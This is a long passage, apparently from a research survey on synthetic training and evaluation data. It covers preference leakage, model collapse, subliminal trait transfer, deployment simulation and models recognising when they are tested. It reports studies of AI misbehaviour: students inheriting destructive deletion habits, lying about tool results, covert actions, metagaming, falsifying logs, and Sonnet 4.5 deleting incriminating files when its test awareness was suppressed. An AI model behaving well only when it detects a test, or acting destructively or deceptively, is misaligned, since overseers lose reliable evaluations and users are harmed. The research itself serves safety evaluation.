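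The usual remedy for a judge model that favours its own text is to use a judge from another model family. This matters most when the judge wrote only one of the two answers being compared. If it wrote both, as in self-rewarding, the bias gives neither answer an advantage.

### Judges that favour their students

Using a different model as the judge does not prevent bias if the model under test was trained on that judge's output. Li and colleagues call this problem preference leakage. It mainly distorts evaluation, because a developer comparing two sets of training data may choose the one that happens to match the judge's preferences.

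In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small base model on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge the students against one another. For each student, they calculated:

leakage = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

The average covers the two teachers in the comparison. If a student of GPT-4o wins 60% of the time with GPT-4o as judge and 40% with Gemini, the average is 50% and the leakage is 20%. The table averages the leakage over both students and two benchmarks.

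| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o and Llama could both be biased and still score zero in the last row. If they have the same biases, each will favour both students equally.

Leakage fell as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 8.9% when the judges were other models from the teacher's series and 2.8% when they came from older series. Leakage also depended on what the teacher supplied. It was 23.6% after fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, but 5.2% after DPO on pairs that the teacher only labelled. Generated labels therefore seem to pass on much less of a model's style than generated answers.

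Style and formatting explain part of the effect. The judges did about as well as guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Paraphrasing worked less well in a more realistic test. When GPT-4 judged its students' answers on human-labelled comparisons, the bias was 17.8 points without paraphrasing and 18.7 with it. Asking the judge to reason first reduced the bias to 15.6 points. Correcting the judge's scores with a separate calibration set reduced it to 7.3, the only large improvement.

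### How rare content disappears

Models repeatedly trained on generated text can lose whatever was rare in the original data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The tails of the distribution disappear first, and later the output becomes much less varied.

Suppose that one in every 100 questions about household cleaners comes from somebody whose eyes already sting. A developer trains a model on 100 questions, has it write 100 new ones, trains the next model only on those, and repeats. If each model reproduces the shares in its data perfectly, only chance can change them. The first generated set still has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no such question, in which case the category can never return. If the set contains two, the category's share doubles and it is less likely to disappear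 in the next round.

| Generation | Chance that the category has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

Larger samples slow this down. With 1,000 questions per generation, the chance of losing the category in the first round is less than 1 in 20,000, but after ten rounds it is about 18%. The category's average share over many repetitions stays at 1%, because its growth in the runs where it survives offsets its loss in the others. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, in this idealised setting, a single category eventually takes over completely. A category that starts at 1% has a 1% chance of taking over.

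Real models add errors of their own. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on real text, then fine-tuned each later generation on text from the one before. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 34 after training on the real text and rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained without it. Keeping a random 10% of the original data limited the loss to a minor one, though those models also trained for twice as many passes. Generating text by searching for likely continuations, instead of sampling at random, probably made the problem worse.

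### Keeping the real data

Developers rarely throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacing the data in each round with adding generated data to everything collected before. For linear regression, they proved how the error on real test data behaves after n rounds:

error when replacing = c × n (a result from earlier work)

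error when adding = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds 1.645 × c

Here c is the error of the first model, trained only on real data. After ten rounds, the error is 10c if each new batch replaces the earlier data and 1.55c if the data accumulates. The tenth batch makes up a tenth of the accumulated data, so its noise adds a hundredth as much squared error as it would if the model were trained on that batch alone.

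The proof does not cover neural networks, for which the evidence is experimental and the results varied. In language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, test error did not rise when data accumulated. However, the "real" data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tested whether models could retain an original dataset, not the variety of human writing. Test error also held steady in a model of molecules. In a model of faces, it still rose, though more slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

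In the example with 100 questions, the question about stinging eyes can't disappear if the original data is kept. There is still about a 5% chance that none of the first ten generated batches contains another one, which would leave it as one question in 1,100.

Later papers differ on how well accumulation protects against collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes one result in which collapse persists with mixed data, and an argument that accumulation only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained only on real data. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers use "collapse" for both unbounded error and a bounded loss of quality. A limit of 1.645c rules out unbounded error but still allows a model 64.5% worse than the first one. *A Probabilistic Perspective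 on Model Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that regularly adding new real data prevents collapse, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also stresses the need for a high enough share of real data.

Lambert associates collapse in practice mostly with unfiltered, repetitive text from a single model, and thinks developers can largely avoid it. This is a practitioner's judgement, but it fits the evidence. An alignment dataset usually goes through few generations, and training starts from a model already trained on a great deal of human text. Even so, rare kinds of request can disappear from the data in the first round.

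### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference to another model through unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A teacher model receives a system prompt telling it that it loves cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer containing anything but numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt, then ask for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning. The same procedure can also pass on a tendency to give malicious answers.

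The numbers look random, but the teacher's prompt slightly changes which ones it produces. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises two findings about how traits transfer. Most of the transfer depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would produce different tokens. The prompt also acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector as it fits the numbers. If both models have the same internal structure, the change that best reproduces a cat-loving teacher's numbers also gives the student a liking for cats.

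Deliberative alignment and Anthropic's honeypot data also train a student model on answers written under instructions that it never sees. Some of the benefit could therefore come from subliminal learning, with the student picking up the instructed attitude through more than the visible reasoning, though this is speculation.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo show that shared starting weights help a great deal but are not necessary. They trained thousands of small students on number lists and counted those that preferred the target animal more than every control student did. By chance, this group would rarely exceed about 4% of students.

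| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

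In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Larger chat models show a sharper divide between same-family and cross-family transfer. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from a malicious teacher. When both were Qwen models, the student gave malicious answers 45% of the time, but when they came from different families, the rate never exceeded 1%. A shared base model didn't guarantee transfer, since Llama students of a Llama teacher also stayed below 1%.

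Nief and colleagues found that transfer also depends on training settings and the prompt, and concluded that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. Transfer was strongest with medium-sized matrices and disappeared when they trained every weight. A student trained under Qwen's default system prompt named wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training.

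*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a blog post, challenges the claim about LoRA. With better learning rates and up to a million examples, transfer occurred with LoRA matrices of every size and with full fine-tuning. For the larger matrices, training twice on 25,800 different examples produced more transfer than training 40 times on 10,000. Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full fine-tuning. Small experiments may therefore understate the risk for developers who generate very large datasets.

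### From numbers to agents and preference pairs

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether a student model inherits a dangerous habit from the model that generates its training data. They trained a Llama model to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for tasks that didn't require deletion. They discarded any plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns such as "remov" and "wipe", and trained the student on the rest.

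The student then faced ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, with both destructive and harmless tools available. It chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The short, decisive format of the plans caused part of this increase, since a control student whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format did so 6.9% of the time. In a simulation that carried out the actions, 33.9% of the student's runs ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the control and 6.4% for the original model.

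The filter may have carried some of the signal. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, depending on the training run, but almost none of the controls', so the surviving tasks differed. This can't be the whole explanation, because the habit also passed between larger models whose plans mostly survived the filter.

Selection alone can pass on a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that starts with ordinary preference pairs and leaves every word and label unchanged. For each pair, it measures how much a prompt describing the trait strengthens a model's preference for the chosen answer:

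score = log(P(chosen) / P(rejected)) with the prompt − log(P(chosen) / P(rejected)) without it

If the chosen answer is twice as likely as the rejected one without the prompt and three times as likely with it, the score is log(3/2), or 0.41. Training on the highest-scoring pairs gives the student the trait, even if a different model scored them. The researchers selected these pairs deliberately, and an ordinary quality filter would probably have a much weaker effect. But even if people write all the answers, the student could still inherit traits from a model that decides which ones to keep.

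### What a content filter can catch

A content filter can remove a false claim, a dangerous instruction or an explicit statement of the unwanted trait if it can recognise the fault. If the filter and the generator share a fault, such as being over-cautious, examples with that fault will pass. Because the filter examines examples one at a time, it also can't add kinds of request that are missing from the data, or detect a pattern that only shows up across thousands of harmless examples.

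Dang and colleagues encountered the last problem when they added a second filter, a language model that had caught all five destructive plans in a small test. It removed one of 1,200 plans, and the student's destructive habit did not weaken. Removing words directly related to a trait is no more reliable. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), the student still acquired a preference when that preference's own token was excluded from the training loss. Tang and colleagues found that excluding animal names in a similar setting greatly reduced transfer but did not eliminate it when teacher and student were the same model.

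Rewritten text can also carry traits of the model that rewrote it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models with favourite animals paraphrased unrelated text. Students trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases named dolphins 53.1% of the time, against 34.0% for students of a neutral teacher. The rise was smaller for eagles and unclear for owls, and earlier attempts with dogs and flies failed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced the effect with tigers on a Llama model, using a stricter filter. A final rewrite, which mattered greatly in Anthropic's advice data, can therefore improve an answer and still carry the rewriting model's hidden traits.

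### Changing the sources

Deduplication can increase the share of rare content that is still in the dataset. Suppose that 60 of 100 generated questions are near-copies and one is about stinging eyes. Cutting the 60 to 10 leaves 50 questions and doubles the rare one's share to 2%. Deduplication can't restore a question that is already missing, and it doesn't correct a bias that appears in many differently worded answers.

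Using several generators dilutes the traits inherited from any one of them. Li and colleagues replaced part of a teacher's data with answers from humans or other models. Preference leakage fell as the teacher's share shrank, but they found no share small enough to eliminate it reliably. Mixing helps less if the generators learned from one another or from similar data, because they may then have the same gaps.

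The strongest precaution against subliminal traits is to use a teacher with a different base model from the student's, but this conflicts with the benefits of on-policy data. A developer who wants on-policy data can at least check any prompt or extra training given to the copy of the student that generates it. An unrelated judge reduces both self-preference and preference leakage, but it may still share common biases, such as a preference for long answers, so the developer also needs some human labels.

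Some newer defences act during training. Liu and colleagues penalised changes in the direction associated with a known trait. This reduced malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% in a Qwen student without lowering its accuracy on the number task, but the developer must know the trait in advance. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that does not require this knowledge. The method assumes that the teacher expresses the trait consistently across tasks, and it has so far been tested on one 7-billion-parameter model. The method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* searches for a prompt that would explain the data, which can reveal a trait that nobody suspected.

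Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations instead of relying on inspection of the data. Testing one trained student may not be enough, because three runs of their main experiment, with the same models and procedure, produced students that chose destruction 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of the time.

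## How generated data differ from real use

Dang and colleagues' advice to test the trained student works only if the tests resemble real use, and generated data often don't. Training on such data can teach a model the wrong habits, and testing with them can give developers a false picture of its safety.

### Where the differences lie

Generated data can leave out whole topics, such as questions from people whose eyes already sting from a household cleaner. The wording also differs, since a generated version of that question will probably be a complete, polite sentence, while a real user might type only a few words, some of them misspelled.

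Artificial users can also behave oddly over several messages. In one test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model playing the user stated a firm political opinion, then switched to the opposite one as soon as Claude gave a balanced reply. After the third switch, Claude objected that people don't change their minds this way and said it thought the user was testing it.

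Real tasks can be much longer than training examples, and small risks add up over many steps. If each step carries an independent 0.1% chance of an unwanted action, a 500-step task has a 39% chance of at least one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model trained for long tasks, it failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and monitoring.

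Simulated tools also differ from real ones. A simulated search engine tends to return a tidy list of results, while a real one may time out or return an error page.

A deployed model also has to continue from its own earlier answers, including bad ones, which developers usually filter out of training conversations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a test of this, using 260 turns from real conversations that users had shared as feedback, in which earlier Claude models had gone along with beliefs that seemed disconnected from reality. Each new model wrote the next reply, so it often had to contradict what the assistant had already said. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic attributes this to training that favoured pushback, which also sometimes made Haiku harsh.

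Attacks are also far more common in safety datasets than in ordinary traffic, because those datasets are designed to expose failures. In principle, this difference is the easiest to correct.

### Reweighting a test

Let p(x) be the share of real use made up of input x, and q(x) its share of the generated data. The loss is any measure of how badly the model does on an input, such as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Its average in real use is:

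E_deploy[loss] = Σ p(x) · loss(x) = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · loss(x) = E_generated[loss × p/q]

The middle step only multiplies and divides by q(x). A developer can therefore estimate the model's performance in real use by running it on generated inputs and weighting each result by p(x)/q(x).

Suppose a model fails on 1% of ordinary prompts and 20% of attacks. A test set contains equal numbers of each, but attacks make up only 0.1% of real traffic.

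| Type of prompt | Failure rate | Share of test (q) | Share of traffic (p) | Weight (p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 50% | 99.9% | 1.998 |
| Attack | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.002 |

The model's failure rate on the unweighted test is 10.5%. With the weights, it is 0.5 × 1% × 1.998 + 0.5 × 20% × 0.002, or about 1.02%. Both figures are correct, but only the second estimates how often the model will fail in use.

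Using the failure rate on the test set instead of the rate in real traffic can reverse a decision. Suppose further safety training halves failures on attacks to 10% but raises failures on ordinary prompts to 1.2%, perhaps through over-refusal. The failure rate on the test set falls from 10.5% to 5.6%, while the rate in traffic rises from 1.02% to 1.21%. The training may still be worthwhile if attacks do enough harm. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary failure, the loss should count it 100 times, and the average loss then falls from about 3.0 to 2.2 per hundred prompts.

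Reweighting fails when the generated data don't cover part of real use, because the identity requires q(x) to be above zero wherever p(x) is. Suppose 5% of traffic consists of long jobs with tools, and the model fails on 30% of them and about 1% of everything else. If the test contains none of these long jobs, it has no results from them to reweight. The reweighted failure rate is then still about 1%, while the true rate is about 2.5%.

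Very thin coverage is nearly as bad as none. If long jobs make up 5% of real use but only one in 10,000 test prompts, each gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.0001, or 500. A test of 10,000 prompts would contain about one long job, and long jobs would add either 0 or 5 percentage points to the estimate depending on that single result.

Nobody knows p(x) for every possible message. Developers can estimate the shares of broad categories, such as attacks, but reweighting by category assumes that generated attacks are about as hard to resist as real ones. Developers can use the same identity in training by weighting each example's loss by p/q, but the same problems apply.

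### Simulating a deployment with old conversations

A developer can start from real prompts instead of correcting an artificial set. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of conversations with a released model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. Judge models then counted how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or lying about the results of a tool. The researchers used these rates as forecasts and checked them after release by running the same judges on real traffic.

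The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, held between August 2025 and March 2026. Roughly 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the others. The main comparison was with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Challenging Prompts covers nine kinds of disallowed content, so there were nine changes to predict for each of three successive releases, or 27 in total.

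| Changes in misbehaviour rates between releases | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of at least 1.5 times, direction correct | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| All changes, direction correct | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts in the first row concern extremist content. Neither GPT-5 nor any of the three newer models failed on those prompts, so the method could only predict a tie. Missing these changes is a real weakness, but the method didn't predict them in the wrong direction. The 92% figure also covers only changes that turned out to be large, and a developer can't know before release which changes will be.

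For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with a much simpler forecast, which was harder to beat. This forecast assumed that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test found no evidence that it was better overall (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation therefore seems most useful for detecting changes, and adds little when a new model behaves much like the old one.

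The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, but they improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release. They finalized the revised forecasts before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the comparison methods, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

### A 21-fold error

The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically fairly close. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically give a forecast of about 15 or 7. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the rate was the same as GPT-5.2's would have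 been off by a factor of about 3.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference between these results and GPT-5.4's real behaviour had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's conversations to measure the effect of using older conversations. That effect includes both changes in what users asked and differences in the assistant's earlier turns.

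The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software for running the model differed from the production software, and say they have since fixed this. Old conversations were therefore a better substitute for new ones than might have been expected, at least between models this similar.

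Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find unexpected problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated replies would have found it before release. The test was retrospective and covered only one fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence that the method would find subtler ones.

A sample of conversations will usually miss very rare behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million, but would occur about 100 times in a service that handles a billion. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failure seems likely, then reweighting the results to correct for it. This still can't find failures that depend on a tool or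 ability that no old conversation contains.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. These are conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to make public in exchange for free access. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing.

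Predictions from WildChat were better on average than the age of its data might suggest, but they were much worse for some kinds of misbehaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) grouped six kinds connected with agentic work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Prediction errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains few agentic conversations. About 67% of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

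Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for generating artificial conversations that probe for serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked the 11 models in both sets of results almost identically, agreeing on 53 of 55 pairs. This could mean that generated scenarios and ordinary chats reveal the same underlying tendencies. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest another explanation, that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as poor judgement about when to refuse, rather than the rare, serious ones it is designed to detect. In either case, generated tests may be good enough to rank models even when they can't predict how often a model will misbehave.

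These results all concern evaluation data. Williams and colleagues didn't train any models on real or generated conversations, so their study is only indirect evidence about training data. If generated test prompts look different from real ones, training prompts made by similar methods probably do too. But training data can be useful without matching real use. Li and colleagues trained models on single-turn conversations and saw better behaviour in tests with emails and tools, though those tests were also artificial. A direct experiment would train one copy of a model on real prompts and another on generated prompts, with the same kind of answers and labels, and compare them on later user traffic.

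### How easily models recognise a test

The differences matter more if a model can notice them. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9–100% of conversations from every group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of those from simulated deployment. The real conversations it misclassified mostly involved users testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

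These percentages are less impressive than they seem, because the traditional tests included competition mathematics and coding benchmarks, which are easy to tell apart from ordinary chats. The model's reasoning relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

Removing such signs might not be enough for more capable models. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) studied open models of modest size from the Gemma, Phi and Llama families. The smaller models relied on the prompt's format to recognize a test, while the larger ones often recognized it from the situation.

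*EvalDetectBench* (2026) separates the ability to recognise a test from the tendency to think about it and act on the conclusion. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it was in an evaluation in 16.6% of runs, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked the models to classify situations as tests or real use, Sonnet 4.5 was no better than its predecessors, so it had apparently become more inclined to raise the possibility of a test without getting better at recognising one.

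A model's internal activations can also reflect the difference when its output doesn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes, simple classifiers that read these activations, could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models tested. The best probe for each model had an AUROC score above 0.7, which is clearly better than guessing but far from reliable. AUROC is the chance that a probe correctly ranks a random pair containing one prompt of each kind, so guessing would score 0.5.

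### Better values or better recognition

When safety training reduces misbehaviour in a test, the model may have acquired better values, or it may have become better at recognising the test. A simple formula shows why the result alone can't distinguish them:

misbehaviour in the test = a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₀

Here a is the share of test runs that the model identifies as tests, m₁ is its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and m₀ is its rate in the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that m₁ is 1% and m₀ is 25%. If the model recognises 20% of the tests, it misbehaves in 20.2% of test runs. If training changes only the recognition rate, raising it to 90%, misbehaviour in tests falls to 3.4%. In real use, where the model rarely identifies a run as a test, the rate would stay close to 25%.

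This is also a coverage problem. If every test contains a sign that real conversations lack, the generated data contain no inputs like those in real conversations, and reweighting can't add them.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) is a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception. The researchers used deliberative alignment to teach models rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that a user needs. Across 26 tests unlike the training data, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in an alignment test. When the researchers manipulated that belief, models took fewer covert actions if they thought they were being tested and more if they didn't. Recognizing the tests therefore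 explains some of the improvement, though the experiment doesn't establish how much.

### Suppressing awareness in Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tried to measure that share in Sonnet 4.5, one of the two released models it had trained on honeypot scenarios. Its researchers found directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent ideas such as fake content or fictional situations, then suppressed them one at a time during the tests.

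| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions | Most misaligned actions with awareness suppressed | Sonnet 4, misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated honeypots, very similar to training data | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The first row is a concern for anyone who trains on test-like data. Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on the honeypots depended partly on recognising them as tests. Suppressing the direction with the largest effect left it only slightly better than Sonnet 4, though most directions had smaller effects, between 0% and 5%. Suppressing ten randomly chosen directions produced no misaligned actions in the honeypots, so the effect wasn't simply the result of disturbing the model. On research sabotage, nearly all of the improvement over Sonnet 4 remained.

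In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete files that would expose its own misconduct, and did not mention a test. When the activation direction associated with being tested was suppressed, it deleted the files. This suggests that awareness of testing can influence a model without appearing in what it writes, although the intervention may also have damaged the model's reasoning.

These measurements could be wrong in either direction. Suppression may leave some awareness of the test intact, which would make the model look better than it is, or it may also disturb the model's grasp of ethics, which would make it look worse. Anthropic adds that noticing a test might simply remind the model of its principles, which would explain the results without elaborate deception. That would be less sinister, but a model that needs the reminder would still behave worse when nothing in the conversation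 suggests a test.

### After the honeypots were gone

Anthropic left such scenarios out of Opus 4.5's training and relied on conversations like those in its advice dataset. An early version of the model mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose again during training, and the final model mentioned them about as often as Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic suspects that some of the new data unintentionally taught the model to look for honeypots, even though the data contained none. This data encouraged the model to think about why a user might send a particular message, and one possible reason is that the user is testing it.

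Even so, removing the honeypots may have helped. Suppressing Opus 4.5's awareness of being tested increased misbehaviour only slightly, and only in a few tests, and suppressing random directions sometimes had similar effects. Opus 4.5 appears to depend less on recognising the test, although Anthropic used different directions and partly different tests for the two models. Anthropic also changed more than the honeypots, so their removal may not explain the whole difference.

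Later models have continued to remark on being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, reports significantly more such remarks than in earlier models, but only modest effects on behaviour. According to thezvi's account of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, that model also commented on being evaluated more than Opus 4.7 did. Petri's measurements of evaluation awareness ranked the two models in the opposite order, but Anthropic thought these results were wrong.

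### Metagaming

A model's awareness of being tested can also grow without any alignment data. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines a stage of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and included no alignment scenarios. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

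Metagaming is a broader term for reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the model when the situation mentions neither. It includes reasoning about whether a hidden program will check an answer, and doesn't require a belief about whether the situation is a test, training or real use. Metagaming increased in both capability and alignment tests, even in a scenario where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. Training on scored tasks probably encourages metagaming, since reasoning about how the scoring works can lead to more reward.

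OpenAI also compared a version from late in this stage with the released o3, which had been through safety training.

| Scenario | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Quiz in which a high score has bad consequences for the model | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
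| Temptation to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The last row may show that safety training worked, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about scoring. The quiz shows that metagaming doesn't always produce good behaviour. In other scenarios, the model reasoned at length about scoring and misbehaved about as often as before.

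Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use than in alignment tests. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic and in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal coding work. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew where it was deployed. Williams and colleagues found metagaming in GPT-5.2's reasoning in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62–76% of samples from alignment tests. Results from alignment tests are therefore weak evidence about behaviour in ordinary use.

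### Real openings and their privacy costs

The most direct way to make generated data more like real use is to start from the openings of real conversations, which already contain realistic topics, wording and earlier turns. A developer could use these openings for training as well as testing, and have a model write only the answer. GPT-Red's converted tasks are a similar use of material that OpenAI already had.

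Using real conversations puts users' privacy at risk. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to improve its models with them, removed identifying information automatically, and published only totals. Removing names doesn't always hide who is speaking, because details of an unusual illness or a dispute at work may identify them. Training on real conversations adds a risk that testing with them doesn't, because a model can memorise its training text and repeat it to strangers. Gao and Yang's differentially private method reduces that risk for preference data, but it replaces the real prompts with public ones, which loses much of the realism.

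Protecting privacy also creates gaps in coverage. OpenAI's study left out temporary chats, business accounts and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. People may well choose temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, in which case the simulation is less informative about the conversations where a bad answer could do the most damage.

### Realistic tools

Tools are difficult to simulate because their responses depend on the state of the outside world. An unreleased model can't safely be tested on live systems because it could leak data or delete files, which the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

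A test of the simulator used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw one real and one simulated continuation of a session and was asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The original conversation also helps the simulator reproduce failed connections and similar problems, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

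The result is encouraging, but GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the basis of the judge, so the two may have overlooked the same flaws. The researchers also chose sessions for which they had the complete state of the code, and few outside developers would have records this complete.

A simpler simulation can still be useful. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer service agents with invented tool responses in the correct format. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls before they reached customers. Most of the work went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems and keeping it up to date. Nubank uses the tests to screen candidate agents but still relies on results from live customers to decide what to deploy.

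### Fresh traffic and fixed behaviour

Real data go out of date. In OpenAI's traffic, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to system prompts may explain some of this, but Williams and colleagues conclude that recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts than a long history. Even recent traffic can't reveal how people will use an ability that doesn't exist yet, as the failures of OpenAI's long-running model showed.

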